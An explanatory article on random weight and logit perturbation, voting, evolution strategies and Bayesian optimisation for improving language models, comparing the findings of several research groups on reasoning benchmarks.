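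Dufour and colleagues recovered much of the improvement on Countdown by changing a single block of layers. Even changing one component of the first block recovered at least 85% of it. Finally, they left all the weights unchanged and altered the model's logits, the scores it computes for every token (a word or part of a word) it could write next. They gave each copy of the model its own random list of additions to these scores and used the same list for every token of every answer. For example, one copy might slightly favour the word "so" throughout, while another avoids it. As in RandOpt, they tested the copies on a small set of questions, kept the best 50 and took a vote.

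They also tried a standard method that involves no search. The original model answers each question 50 times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and the most common answer wins. The percentages for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct were:

| Task | Original model | Random weights, N = 5,000 | Random logits, N = 1,000 | Vote without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6 | 91.7 | 90.7 | 92.1 |
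| GSM8K | 87.5 | 89.8 | 91.9 | 89.4 |
| MATH-500 | 63.3 | 80.7 | 81.3 | 77.7 |
| MBPP | 64.3 | 76.1 | 73.2 | 74.4 |
| USPTO | 28.6 | 42.6 | 42.7 | 36.3 |

With equal numbers of guesses, random weights and random logits were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each was better in three of the other six. Dufour and colleagues conclude that the gains come from producing varied answers, discarding bad copies and voting, so the gains are not evidence of experts hidden in the surrounding weights.

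The last column matters most to the dispute. Gan and Isola reported only 66.8% on Countdown for voting without search on the same model, which made RandOpt look much better than voting alone. Dufour and colleagues obtained 92.1%, which reverses the comparison. Voting alone doesn't explain everything, however. On a 1.5-billion-weight model, it reached at most 34.3% on Countdown, compared with 37.4% for random weights, because selection helps when many of the unfiltered answers are bad.

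Some of the selected models had not learned the task in any useful sense. On the chemistry task, random changes raised the same 1.5-billion-weight model's score to 24.9%, but the changed model gave the most common answer to 76% of the questions. Always giving that answer would have scored 31.9%.

Gan and Isola measured the solution densities by scoring each altered model alone, so voting cannot account for them. But a changed preference for certain tokens could improve a single model's score, so the densities don't show that the altered models reason differently. Dufour and colleagues found that a linear approximation, which treats a small change to the weights as a shift in the logits, correctly predicted 89.7% of the changes in the top-ranked token at σ = 0.001 but only 47.2% at σ = 0.004. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko found a much narrower linear range, but the two results are compatible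 because they studied a smaller model and measured the loss, which can curve sharply even when the logits change linearly.

Dufour and colleagues accept that useful structure may exist in the weights. Their language experiments used models with at most 7 billion weights, while the highest densities occurred at 32 billion. They looked for this structure in an image model with 6.7 billion weights by randomly altering the network and refitting its final classifier for each kind of image. This gained at most one point, whereas altering the class scores gained 5 to 6 points on two data sets whose test images differed from the training images.

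### Learning from all the scores

RandOpt uses scores only to select the best random changes, while evolution strategies use every score to estimate which direction improves performance. Each round of an evolution strategy tests N random changes to the weights, ε₁ to ε_N, multiplies each by its score relative to the average, and moves the weights along the sum, without backpropagation. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) showed that this method can fine-tune all the weights of language models with billions of parameters.

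The linear model shows how much this gains. Every change contains a small component along the gradient, and multiplying by the score makes these components point the same way, so their sum grows in proportion to N. The other components have random signs and partly cancel, so their total length grows only as √(N·D). When N is much smaller than D, the cosine between the summed direction and the gradient is therefore about √(N/D). A step of length σ√D in that direction gains

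σ|a|√D × √(N/D) = σ|a|√N.

For N = 5,000 the factor is about 71, compared with 4 for keeping the best guess. Even 30 guesses give a factor of 5.5. These figures ignore curvature and noise in the scores, which both reduce the gain.

In Gan and Isola's experiments, evolution strategies ran 167 rounds of 30 guesses, about the same as the 5,000 evaluations that RandOpt used. With one answer per question, they raised the 1.5-billion-weight model's accuracy on GSM8K to 71.7%, about four points above the best single RandOpt model. This advantage is in the direction the calculation suggests but much smaller than the factors of 71 and 4. Accuracy has a ceiling, and a better step along a slope may not produce many more correct answers.

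Cendra and colleagues instead used the scores to fit a statistical model over 64 random directions in weight space. The model predicts the score of any combination of these directions and how uncertain that prediction is. They then used Bayesian optimisation, repeatedly testing the combination that looked most promising and updating the model with the result. With 200 evaluations, this matched or beat the best of 1,000 RandOpt guesses in most settings. On Countdown, with a model of half a billion weights, it reached 9.3%, compared with 6.8% for RandOpt. Blind guessing in the same 64-dimensional subspace did no better than guessing in the full space, as expected from the cancellation described earlier. The subspace helps only a search that uses earlier scores to choose its next guess, because 200 evaluations can reveal a pattern in 64 dimensions but not in half a billion.

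A more effective search also selects more strongly for lucky scores. Suppose 1,000 models all have a true accuracy of 80%, and their luck on a test of 200 questions is independent. The best would score about 89% on that test but about 80% on new questions. Cendra and colleagues saw this kind of overfitting when they ranked all 200 candidates from one search by selection score. Accuracy on new questions rose with the selection score across the lower three quarters of the candidates, then levelled off while the selection score rose another eight points. On MATH-500, Bayesian optimisation achieved the highest selection scores but did worse than the original model on new questions. In a test on GSM8K, using 1,000 selection questions instead of 200 raised the final accuracy.

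One of ten searches on a 3-billion-weight model found a candidate that solved 34.5% of Countdown puzzles, while the average search reached 19.7%. Later searches didn't find it again, even in the same subspace. Rare, much better solutions may therefore exist near the pretrained weights, among the common small improvements. We can't judge how hard these rare solutions are to find from the density of small improvements.

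### Is parameter space too large for random search?

Vegesna and Dahal claim that parameter space is too large for random search, whether the search draws fresh random samples or makes small random changes. The results above distinguish between these two kinds of search.

Their claim holds for drawing a whole network from scratch, as RandOpt's failure on untrained weights illustrates. It is wrong for random changes in general, because the gain from the best of N small steps doesn't depend on D. Repeating such steps is slow, but not exponentially slow. With T/h = 1,000, matching one well-chosen gradient step takes about 420 rounds of ten guesses, or 4,200 queries, if the slope and curvature stay roughly constant. This slowness is a strong reason to use gradients when they are available, but it doesn't depend on the fraction of parameter space that good networks fill.

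Vegesna and Dahal search over a network's activations, the intermediate values it computes for each image, because they consider this space far smaller than the space of weights. After the first block of their network, each image has 256 × 15 × 15 = 57,600 activations. The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, therefore have about 2.9 billion activations in total, while the network has only a few million weights. The search still succeeds because each image has its own score and is searched separately. A good change for one image is kept whatever happens to the other 49,999, just as a dial on the worn lock stays in place once it has clicked.
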